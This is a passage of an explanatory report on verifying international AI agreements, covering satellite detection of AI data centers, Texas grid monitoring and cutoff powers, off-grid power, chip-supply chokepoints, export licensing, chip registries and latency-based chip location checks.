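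Moving compute abroad would be a bigger problem for proposals that involve inspections or shutdowns, because these all need the host government's cooperation. The draft treaty calls for withholding chips from countries that refuse to join, imposing sanctions on them and, if necessary, disrupting their AI projects.

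## Can outsiders still find the sites?

Inspectors can visit only the data centers they know about. Under a treaty, each government would declare its own covered sites, and other countries would then want to look for any it had not declared. Outsiders can already recognize most large AI data centers from satellite images and public documents. By one recent estimate, the smallest site they can reliably detect is about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but little evidence supports that number.

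### How Epoch AI identifies a data center

A search usually begins with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's data center directory, lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media as its main leads. For example, the New York Times alerted the group to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio.

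From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. These features vary by country. In China, for instance, substations are often indoors, though the cables coming out of the building are still visible.

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show this equipment, but they are taken often enough to show when crews clear the land and put on the roofs. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better can show the individual fans on a cooling unit. Local permits often list the owner's name, the number of planned buildings and the generator capacity. But companies sometimes change their plans after filing, and many local governments don't put permits online.

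Satellite operators don't need a host government's permission, so outsiders can study foreign sites in the same way. As of late November 2026, the largest non-US site in Epoch AI's directory was DayOne Nusajaya, a 473-megawatt campus in Johor, Malaysia.

### From fans to megawatts

Because the chips' electricity ends up as heat, the size of the cooling system is a good guide to the power of the equipment inside. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. It then uses two formulas:

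IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak overhead ratio

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The peak overhead ratio is normally 1.2 for hyperscalers like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. From this, Epoch AI's model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling capacity for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permit implies 211.7 megawatts, less than 1 percent above the model's result.

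Most estimates are less precise than that. Depending on how an operator runs the equipment, its true capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. When Epoch AI could compare the model's results with another figure, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can also cause errors. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

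Researchers can reduce these errors by combining sources. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power each building needs, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. An error within that range could matter to a grid engineer, but not to someone who only wants to know whether Abilene is a major AI site.

Satellite images can also expose misleading company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines Khazna's Ajman data center in the UAE. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 18 days earlier shows that part of the foundation was still missing, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had originally promised to open the site by September 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

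The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI can still identify them by their design, and it expects such buildings to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

### Where does the 10-megawatt limit come from?

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a data center can get before outsiders can't tell it from an ordinary building. Their July 2026 paper divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that as sites shrink, finding undeclared chips becomes unworkable first, because smaller sites look more like their surroundings.

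| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the ground or roof | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-meter container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

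A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has a lot of cooling for its size. It can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings.

The number of sites to check also rises quickly as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use.

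The limit comes from a single test. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer published an image classifier, a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

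The cooling equipment gives some independent support for the number, because cooling towers of this kind are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence is limited. They note that researchers might find smaller sites with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public.

Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than finding one without knowing where to look. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to find from images alone, and says automated searches are still mostly conceptual. Its own analysis focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Searching without a known location would also be expensive for a small research group. Commercial images start at around $15 per square kilometer, so covering Texas once would cost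 at least $10 million, though a government could easily afford that.

The 10-megawatt limit is best understood as the smallest size at which a data center still looks distinctive. Outsiders may still miss some larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't completely rule out even a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Finding an owner and finding a building

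Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's directory gives the locations of sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI had separately traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, because China's 1.12 million is 5.5 percent of the total, close to the share of AI compute that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies.

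Owners are easier to trace than buildings because a few companies buy most of the chips. Sales records might show that Google had acquired a million chips but not which of its many data centers they went to. A government that knows the owner can question the company, but it can't send inspectors without an address. Researchers can also find a large data center without being able to tell whose chips are inside.

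The 15 percent figure comes from an early version of the directory. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the directory covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage roughly tripled because Epoch AI added more sites and companies built new ones.

Epoch AI never searched for much of what is missing from its directory. With some exceptions, it leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it gives priority to the largest sites. A chip that Google installed in an older building in 2023 could be missing even if Google never tried to hide it. Epoch AI also says that there are many data centers below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute.

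The 4.5 million chips without a named owner aren't necessarily hidden either. Of these, 1.12 million are in China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size would have about as much compute as Abilene and need about a gigawatt of power, so it would be extremely hard to conceal. The unaccounted-for chips are more likely to be spread across many places.

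### Satellites, inspections and whistleblowers

Two broad surveys of verification methods give satellites a smaller role than this record might suggest. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate visual and infrared satellite images, human intelligence and physical inspections as highly feasible within a year. The rating means only that there is no major technical obstacle, and it assumes political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of their ratings.

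Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, and they don't want an agreement to depend on finding secret sites. They think detection might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. But 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 chips in total, and each site would draw only about 6 megawatts. They would therefore focus on tracking the chips.

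Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle show on its own whether a country is complying. They count satellite images, including infrared ones, and inspections of suspected sites only as supplementary methods, because these are too limited or too easy to get around. The two can still be useful together, since satellite images can give inspectors a list of places to visit.

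Whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence do count as full layers. Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and one of Google's Gemini papers lists 1,254, and neither total includes most of the people who build and maintain the data centers. But Baker and colleagues don't know how well these methods would work. A government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI may reduce the number of staff a project needs.

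Dispersal could make these methods more or less effective. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. But a training run spread across 100 small sites would need workers at each one, so more people overall might know about it. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers to remain useful even if developers split training among fairly small clusters.

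Infrared images could help show whether a site is operating. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. In January 2026, the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, of a large data center campus in Rockdale, Texas, that mines Bitcoin. The image shows heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026), though SatVu has an interest in promoting its images. Heat can show that thousands of machines are running, but it may not show whether they are working on AI.

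### Dispersal for power still leaves large sites

A developer that spreads out to get more power needs far fewer sites than one that wants to keep each site small. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example would be 300 to 800 megawatts each, or 30 to 80 times the 10-megawatt limit. Keeping every site below the limit would take more than 1,000 sites.

Electricity shortages give developers little reason to split their compute among sites of fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Matching Abilene's compute that way would take more than 100 grid connections, each with its own application.

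Sites that generate their own power may be even easier to recognize, because gas turbines have large exhaust stacks and usually stand in neat rows. An aerial photograph from March 2025 showed 35 turbines at Colossus 1. In July, xAI got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and an October satellite image showed 12, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Scher and Thiergart think monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less likely than a hostile government to set up secret sites. If American developers respond to the power shortage by building a few dozen large campuses, regulators should be able to find them.

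Decentralized training is harder to detect from above. Even if all the chips in the Templar network had been in one building, they would have drawn only about 1.5 megawatts, though a network that small couldn't train a frontier model.

### More compute fits under the limit each year

Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, so the detection threshold is effectively an amount of power. How much compute fits below that threshold depends on the chips. We can calculate how much compute 10 megawatts would support at different sites from the IT power figures in Epoch AI's directory. The Omaha figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which includes a projection for 2028.

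| Site | H100-equivalents per 10 MW of IT power |
|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 4,800 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 8,400 |
| Colossus 2 | 11,800 |
| Google Omaha, projected for the third quarter of 2028 | 22,900 |

Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's power to grow by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its compute grows 4.5-fold. Someone who watched only the cooling equipment would miss most of the growth in compute.

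Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. If a 10-megawatt site has 10,000 H100-equivalents today, a similar site with the newest chips in *t* years would have:

10,000 × 1.6^*t* H100-equivalents

The next table also shows how much training such a site could do in 100 days if its chips averaged 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed.

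| Years from now | H100-equivalents at 10 MW | Training in 100 days | Power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 MW |
| 1 | 16,000 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 MW |
| 3 | 41,000 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 MW |
| 5 | 105,000 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 MW |

A 10-megawatt site can already exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Within about two years, a site that size with the newest chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly what a recent frontier model takes. In five years, 10,000 H100-equivalents might need only a megawatt, and the cooling equipment at such a site could look like a hospital's.

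Whether this makes a rule harder to enforce depends on what the rule covers. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Chip efficiency improves much more slowly, so the largest training runs should need more power and become easier to notice. A rule that covers only those runs could keep working for years.

A rule against reaching a particular level of ability would become harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of that ability would fall by a factor of almost five each year (1.6 × 3). In about a year and a half, a training run that needs 100 megawatts today would need no more than 10.

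### What a site's size can't reveal

Even at a well-known site, outsiders can see the building and estimate its power fairly well, but identifying the chips is harder, and learning what work they do is harder still. Epoch AI often infers the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025 has Nvidia B200 chips.

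Outsiders may also not know who uses the chips. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the Omaha site, even though Google owns the chips there. The uncertainty can be greater when a developer rents compute from another company, because the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret, according to Epoch AI.

The power estimate does put an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. A data center with 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 300 megawatts, could complete around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed. A training run of that size would exceed many of the proposed limits. But overhead images would not show whether the chips had been used for such a run, for answering users' questions, or for thousands of small experiments.

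Measurements inside the data center could help show what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think power use might help distinguish training from inference but is too coarse to show whether a particular kind of training broke a rule. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about combining power readings with data on how the chips communicate, especially if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn what each permitted job looks like in the data. Unlike satellite monitoring, this approach would require the operator's cooperation.

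## Can governments watch or cut off a data center through its electricity supply?

Utilities measure how much electricity their customers use, and Texas officials can make many large data centers stop drawing grid power in an emergency. Five of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include power monitoring. But existing electricity laws are meant to protect the grid and its customers. They don't authorize officials to shut down an AI system, and they barely apply to sites with no grid connection.

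### What does a grid connection reveal?

A data center that wants grid power has to tell its utility a lot before it opens. These are the main records in Texas:

| Record | When it appears | What it shows | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Often years before opening | Location, peak demand, backup generators, similar requests elsewhere in Texas | Utility, ERCOT and the state's utility commission |
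| Grid studies | Before connection | How the site would behave in a disturbance, and which new lines it needs | Utility and ERCOT |
| Metered load | Once the site is running | How much power it draws and when | Utility and ERCOT |
| Tariff filings | Before or during service | Prices and terms for a whole class of customers | The public, though utilities can often keep individual contracts secret |

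Most information about individual sites is confidential. Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law usually called Senate Bill 6, applies to customers that request a new or larger connection for a site whose total demand would exceed 75 megawatts. It requires them to disclose similar requests but lets them withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details. The utility can share these disclosures only with ERCOT and the commission. Customer-specific information that ERCOT gets from utilities under the law is exempt from public records requests.

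The audit that Governor Abbott ordered in August 2026 goes further. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) lists five subjects that each project must cover: public subsidies, electricity use and on-site generation, water and cooling, effects on neighbors, and ownership. A project that doesn't comply can't connect. None of these subjects includes the number of chips or the models they will run.

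ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). The survey includes sites that haven't switched on yet and are as small as 25 megawatts, enough power for about 25,000 H100-equivalents. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 planned data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 megawatts, totaling 8.8 gigawatts. ERCOT will name the projects that didn't respond only in a confidential version of its report.

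ERCOT can also ask some developers for a binding contract with the customer that will use the site. Officials could use the contract to identify the AI company involved, which they often can't do from satellite images. But the officials who receive these documents regulate electricity, and an agency responsible for AI might need a new law to get them.

### Who has to report energy use?

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use, water use and other figures every year. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 500 H100s and is far below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. The European Commission publishes totals rather than figures for each site.

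The United States has no comparable federal requirement in force. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center in its region, so a company with several sites could take part but report on only one. The questions include energy sources, electricity use and servers.

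EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the pilots had to be voluntary because of the type of approval it used. It planned to finish them by September 30, 2026, and then develop a mandatory survey, which must first go through public notice and comment (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). EIA has reason to be careful, because it tried to survey cryptocurrency miners under emergency authority in 2024 and stopped after two companies sued. Kearney of Reuters reports that the companies called that survey rushed and invasive.

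Yearly energy totals would help officials find large sites and check their size, but they would rarely reveal a particular training run. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents and 30 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 48,000 megawatt-hours. Abilene would use that much in two and a half days if the whole campus ran at 70 percent of capacity, so the run would be less than 1 percent of its yearly total. Hourly meter readings would show more, but a campus that always runs near full power might look similar whether it is training a model or answering requests.

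### When can Texas cut off a data center?

Senate Bill 6 created several ways to reduce large customers' electricity demand. ERCOT's separate "ride-through" rule, which requires data centers to stay connected during brief disturbances, added another.

| Power | Which sites | Who gives the order | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to backup or cut demand | Sites covered by the 75-megawatt rule whose backup can supply at least half their demand | ERCOT, through the utility | Grid emergency, after ERCOT has used its other options |
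| Forced cuts | Most customers connected to high-voltage lines after 2025, with no 75-megawatt minimum | The utility | When ERCOT orders blackouts to protect the grid |
| Paid cuts | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | ERCOT, with 24 hours' notice | When ERCOT expects an emergency |
| Conditions on sharing a power plant | New large loads beside an existing plant | Depends on the conditions set by the commission | Usually a grid emergency |
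| Disconnection under the ride-through rule | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines that fail to stay connected | ERCOT | When their continued operation is an imminent risk to the grid |

The first of these powers may not stop any computing. ERCOT can tell the utility to make the data center either start its backup generators or reduce its demand, so a site with enough backup can keep its chips running. The law doesn't exempt the customer from pollution limits, however, so an air permit could restrict how long the generators run. Before using this power, ERCOT has to use up its available market services, which include paying power plants and customers to help. It doesn't have to use up the services that keep the grid's frequency stable.

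Forced cuts are closer to an off switch. Utilities must have a procedure for cutting each covered customer's demand during blackouts, coordinate with the customer where feasible, and install any necessary equipment before the customer connects. Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) treats these cuts as separate from the paid program, which customers can choose not to join. Even in a forced cut, a data center could run on its own generators.

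The commission can attach stricter conditions when a data center shares an existing power plant. In July 2026, it approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on the condition that the site can shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, using a physical breaker if necessary (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). The order could become a model for similar projects. ERCOT has 120 days to study each proposed arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to decide, after which the project counts as approved if the commission hasn't acted.

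The ride-through rule deals with the opposite problem, data centers that disconnect from the grid when the operator needs them to stay on. When the voltage dips, many switch to backup power to protect their equipment, and the sudden loss of demand can destabilize the grid. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes many such events since October 2022. The new rule requires a data center to stay connected for at least half a second if voltage falls to between 50 and 80 percent of normal. It also has to return to 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers.

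A site that fails gets 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan, and 180 to carry it out. But if ERCOT decides that a site is an imminent risk, ERCOT can disconnect the site immediately and keep it off until the owner shows the problem is fixed. This is the only power in the table that could keep a data center off the grid for months. Sites already drawing grid power by November 14, 2025, are exempt unless they later make large enough changes, and so are some that had signed their agreements by then.

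These rules are at different stages:

- **Connection standards.** The commission adopted these on September 18, 2026. Boldt (2026), in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, wrote that the March draft would impose substantial financial and disclosure obligations. The final version drops a non-refundable fee and gives projects more time to switch on, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.
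- **Sharing a power plant.** The commission has adopted the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205*, which sets out the process for new data centers beside existing plants.
- **Demand reductions.** As of early 2026, the commission expected to issue these rules later in the year.
- **Ride-through.** The rule took effect on August 1, 2026.

These powers apply only on ERCOT's grid, which serves about 90 percent of the state's demand, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. They don't cover Meta's site in El Paso, for example, which is on a different grid.

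### Could officials use these powers to stop an AI system?

Texas officials would need other legal authority to stop an AI system, because the powers above depend on the condition of the grid or a site's effect on it, not on what the chips are computing. If a developer broke an AI law while the grid had plenty of spare electricity, ERCOT would have no emergency to act on. A legislature could change this by letting a court or an AI regulator order a utility to disconnect a site.

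Even ERCOT's authority to protect the grid is disputed. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large industrial customers, and the Texas Blockchain Council argued that ERCOT can't impose reliability rules on customers. Others objected that the ride-through rule applied retroactively. ERCOT rejected both arguments in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), and the commission approved the rule in July. Later that month, the two agencies asked for more authority over data centers (Weber, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*, 2026). Since companies contested a rule meant to prevent blackouts, they would almost certainly contest an order that used the same rules to stop a training run.

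Officials have more leverage before a site connects than after, as the pause during the Texas audit shows. A state could make a connection depend on AI-related conditions, such as agreeing to inspections, though it would probably need a new law. Once a site is running, the state would have to enforce those conditions against a company that already has customers and working chips.

Cutting off a gigawatt campus also requires planning. A sudden drop in demand of that size could cause the instability that the ride-through rule is meant to prevent, so the grid operator would want to lower demand gradually. Officials would have to deal with the site's batteries and backup generators too.

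### What changes when a site has its own generators?

A developer that builds its own power plant leaves fewer records with the utility but creates other records. The table compares typical sites, though the details depend on the plant's owner and location.

| | Grid-connected | Bridge-powered | Off-grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds its electricity data | Utility and grid operator | The plant's operator; the utility has the pending connection request | The plant's operator |
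| Who can interrupt the supply | Utility, often on the grid operator's orders | The plant's operator or gas supplier; later also the utility | The plant's operator or gas supplier |
| What can keep it running | Backup generators and batteries | Spare generators, and the grid once connected | Spare generators and any stored fuel |
| Other traces | Substation, grid studies, permits for backup generators | Air permits, gas contracts, pipeline connection, turbine orders or rentals | Air permits, gas contracts, pipeline connection, turbine orders |

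A gas supplier usually needs a reason in its contract or an order from an authority to stop deliveries, so a government can't rely on the supplier's control of the pipeline alone to cut off a data center. Environmental regulators and courts can also stop a plant that breaks pollution law, but only on those grounds, and the process can be slow, as in the NAACP's unresolved case against xAI over its turbines in Southaven.

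Air permits are often the best public record of a self-powered site because they list its generators. But they can come late, as at Southaven, or greatly exaggerate a project, as at Nexus Hubbard in Texas. Gas contracts and turbine orders are more reliable, but companies often keep them private.

If a data center runs on its own turbines while it waits for a grid connection, the utility has a record of its planned demand years before supplying it with any electricity. If the turbines stay as backup after the site connects, the site could keep running when the utility disconnects it, and a drop in metered demand might only mean that the owner had switched to the turbines.

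### Which laws exempt off-grid suppliers?

Off-grid sites already avoid much of Senate Bill 6. Its connection standards apply to customers that request a grid connection, which off-grid sites don't do. Its process for sharing a power plant covers only plants registered as stand-alone generators by September 1, 2025, so a new plant built for a data center doesn't go through it.

State utility law can still be an obstacle. Many states give one utility the exclusive right to sell electricity in an area. A data center may be able to generate its own power, but an outside company that sells it power could be violating the utility's exclusive right. Supporters of off-grid power want states to exempt "consumer-regulated electric utilities", private suppliers that serve customers on site and have no connection to the grid. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) describes a growing effort to pass laws creating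 this exemption and expects them to conflict with existing monopolies.

The DATA Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would exempt these suppliers from federal electricity regulation. FERC couldn't regulate their prices or connections, and they wouldn't have to follow federal reliability standards or certain rules on corporate ownership. In February, McGuireWoods expected the Senate energy committee to consider the bill, but the committee hadn't scheduled a session to amend and vote on it. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be introduced again.

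The Act might change less than it appears to. McGuireWoods notes that a completely separate power system probably already falls outside the main federal electricity law, because it doesn't sell or transmit power across state lines. The Act would mostly make this certain, which could encourage investors. It wouldn't override state monopolies. McGuireWoods lists exemptions only from electricity law, so developers would probably still need air permits, and Congress could still require them to report their chips or training runs.

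Stricter rules for grid customers could also push some developers off the grid. *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, cites the head of an electricity services company, who says that uncertainty over Senate Bill 6 is driving interest in less regulated alternatives. But most developers still want a grid connection eventually, so a modest reporting duty is unlikely to drive many away, while a rule that added a year to the wait for a connection might.

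### Could turbine or transformer makers be a chokepoint?

If governments can't easily control an off-grid site's electricity, they could try to control the equipment that produces it. Large gas turbines and transformers are already hard to get. A data center consultant quoted by Troutman Pepper Locke says only a couple of companies make gas generation equipment with a proven record. A developer that lost access to these companies could face a serious delay.

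Electricity supply would be a much weaker chokepoint than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point to the dominance of TSMC and ASML, and to the fact that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. In the eight proposals, they found controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but none on turbines or transformers.

Utilities also need turbines and transformers to serve homes, hospitals and factories, so a general restriction on power equipment would cause shortages far beyond AI. Under a narrower rule, regulators would have to track each machine to its final user, and a utility could buy a transformer for the grid and then use it to supply a data center. Advanced AI chips have fewer other uses, so controls on them do less harm elsewhere.

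Developers who can't get large turbines can also use small turbines, engines or fuel cells, as many already do. A single 11-megawatt engine could power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a restriction would have to cover very common machines to affect smaller sites. Transformers are harder to replace, but utilities and factories around the world use them, and a buyer might find a used one.

Supply is growing too. Smaller on-site power systems had already become easier to get by early 2026, and high prices give other companies a reason to enter the market. A restriction that worked during the current shortage could therefore become much less effective within a few years. It would also have little effect on generators already in use.

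Turbine manufacturers could be more useful as a source of information. Developers often order turbines years ahead, so a large order can reveal a planned data center well before its chips do. Governments could require manufacturers to report large orders and their destinations. Some of those reports would be misleading, because some buyers want turbines for other purposes.

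## Which controls still work when compute is spread out or abroad?

Chipmaking is far more concentrated than electricity supply, and moving a data center doesn't change who makes its chips. Controls on making and exporting chips can therefore cover ten scattered sites about as well as one campus. Inspections and shutdown orders depend more on location, because someone has to enter the building or have authority over the company that runs it.

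### Chip supply

Koopmanschap and Barten identify four stages of production that have only one to three main suppliers:

| Stage | What it does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker of these machines |
| Fabrication | Turns silicon wafers into processors | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
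| Advanced packaging | Joins the processor and memory into one unit | TSMC, with no current alternative of similar scale and quality |

Governments could track each new chip from the factory to the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could also halt chip production as a last resort. A halt would be enormously expensive and would require several governments to agree.

A chokepoint also works only if the supplier knows who its customers are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. In November 2026, the United States made it harder for chip factories to treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as exempt from export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

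Supply controls can't do much about the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already in use. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold. The problem should shrink as operators replace old chips, though discarded ones could end up with new owners.

### Export licenses

A government that licenses chip exports looks mainly at the destination, the buyer and the intended use, so whether the buyer installs the chips in one building or five matters little. But a company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in another country, and until recently US rules dealt with this poorly.

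A remote access rule from BIS, the US agency that licenses chip exports, took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around limits on physical shipments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that will supply a "significant" amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to such a company's foreign subsidiaries. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, it needs a license then. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

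Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) = 758 H100s

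That many chips have about as much computing capacity as four of Abilene's racks and would draw less than a megawatt, far too little for satellites to single out the building. The rule instead relies on data centers and chip exporters to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers.

Splitting the work among sites doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because the threshold also applies to the combined total at "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as data centers connected to work as one system, for example by dividing computing jobs and keeping copies of the same data. It is less clear how the definition would apply to data centers that belong to unrelated companies. The firm calls the method of adding up sites a key issue for public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027.

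The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American developer could therefore install its own chips in Johor without a license, but a Malaysian company there would need one.

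### Chip registries

A registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry. Since every chip has its own entry, a registry works as well for a thousand small clusters as for one large one, as long as owners report sales and moves.

The United States came close to requiring some of this. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now mostly rescinded, set conditions for companies seeking broad permission to build data centers abroad. According to text published by CustomsMobile, these companies would have had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries. Some could have placed no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a specified group of countries, counting chips owned by their parent companies and subsidiaries.

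A chip registry can be inaccurate because owners might fail to report sales and smugglers won't report them. Regulators therefore need an independent way to check where the chips are.

### How can a chip prove where it is?

The most discussed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, which proves its identity, and sends it back. Signals take about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber, so the server can calculate the greatest possible distance:

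Maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in microseconds ÷ (2 × 5)

If a chip replies to a server over fiber within 2 milliseconds, it can be at most 200 kilometers away. Radio links are faster than fiber, so a more cautious calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum and gives 300 kilometers. Several servers in different places can narrow the location further.

A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, since no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond adds about 20 miles to the estimated distance.

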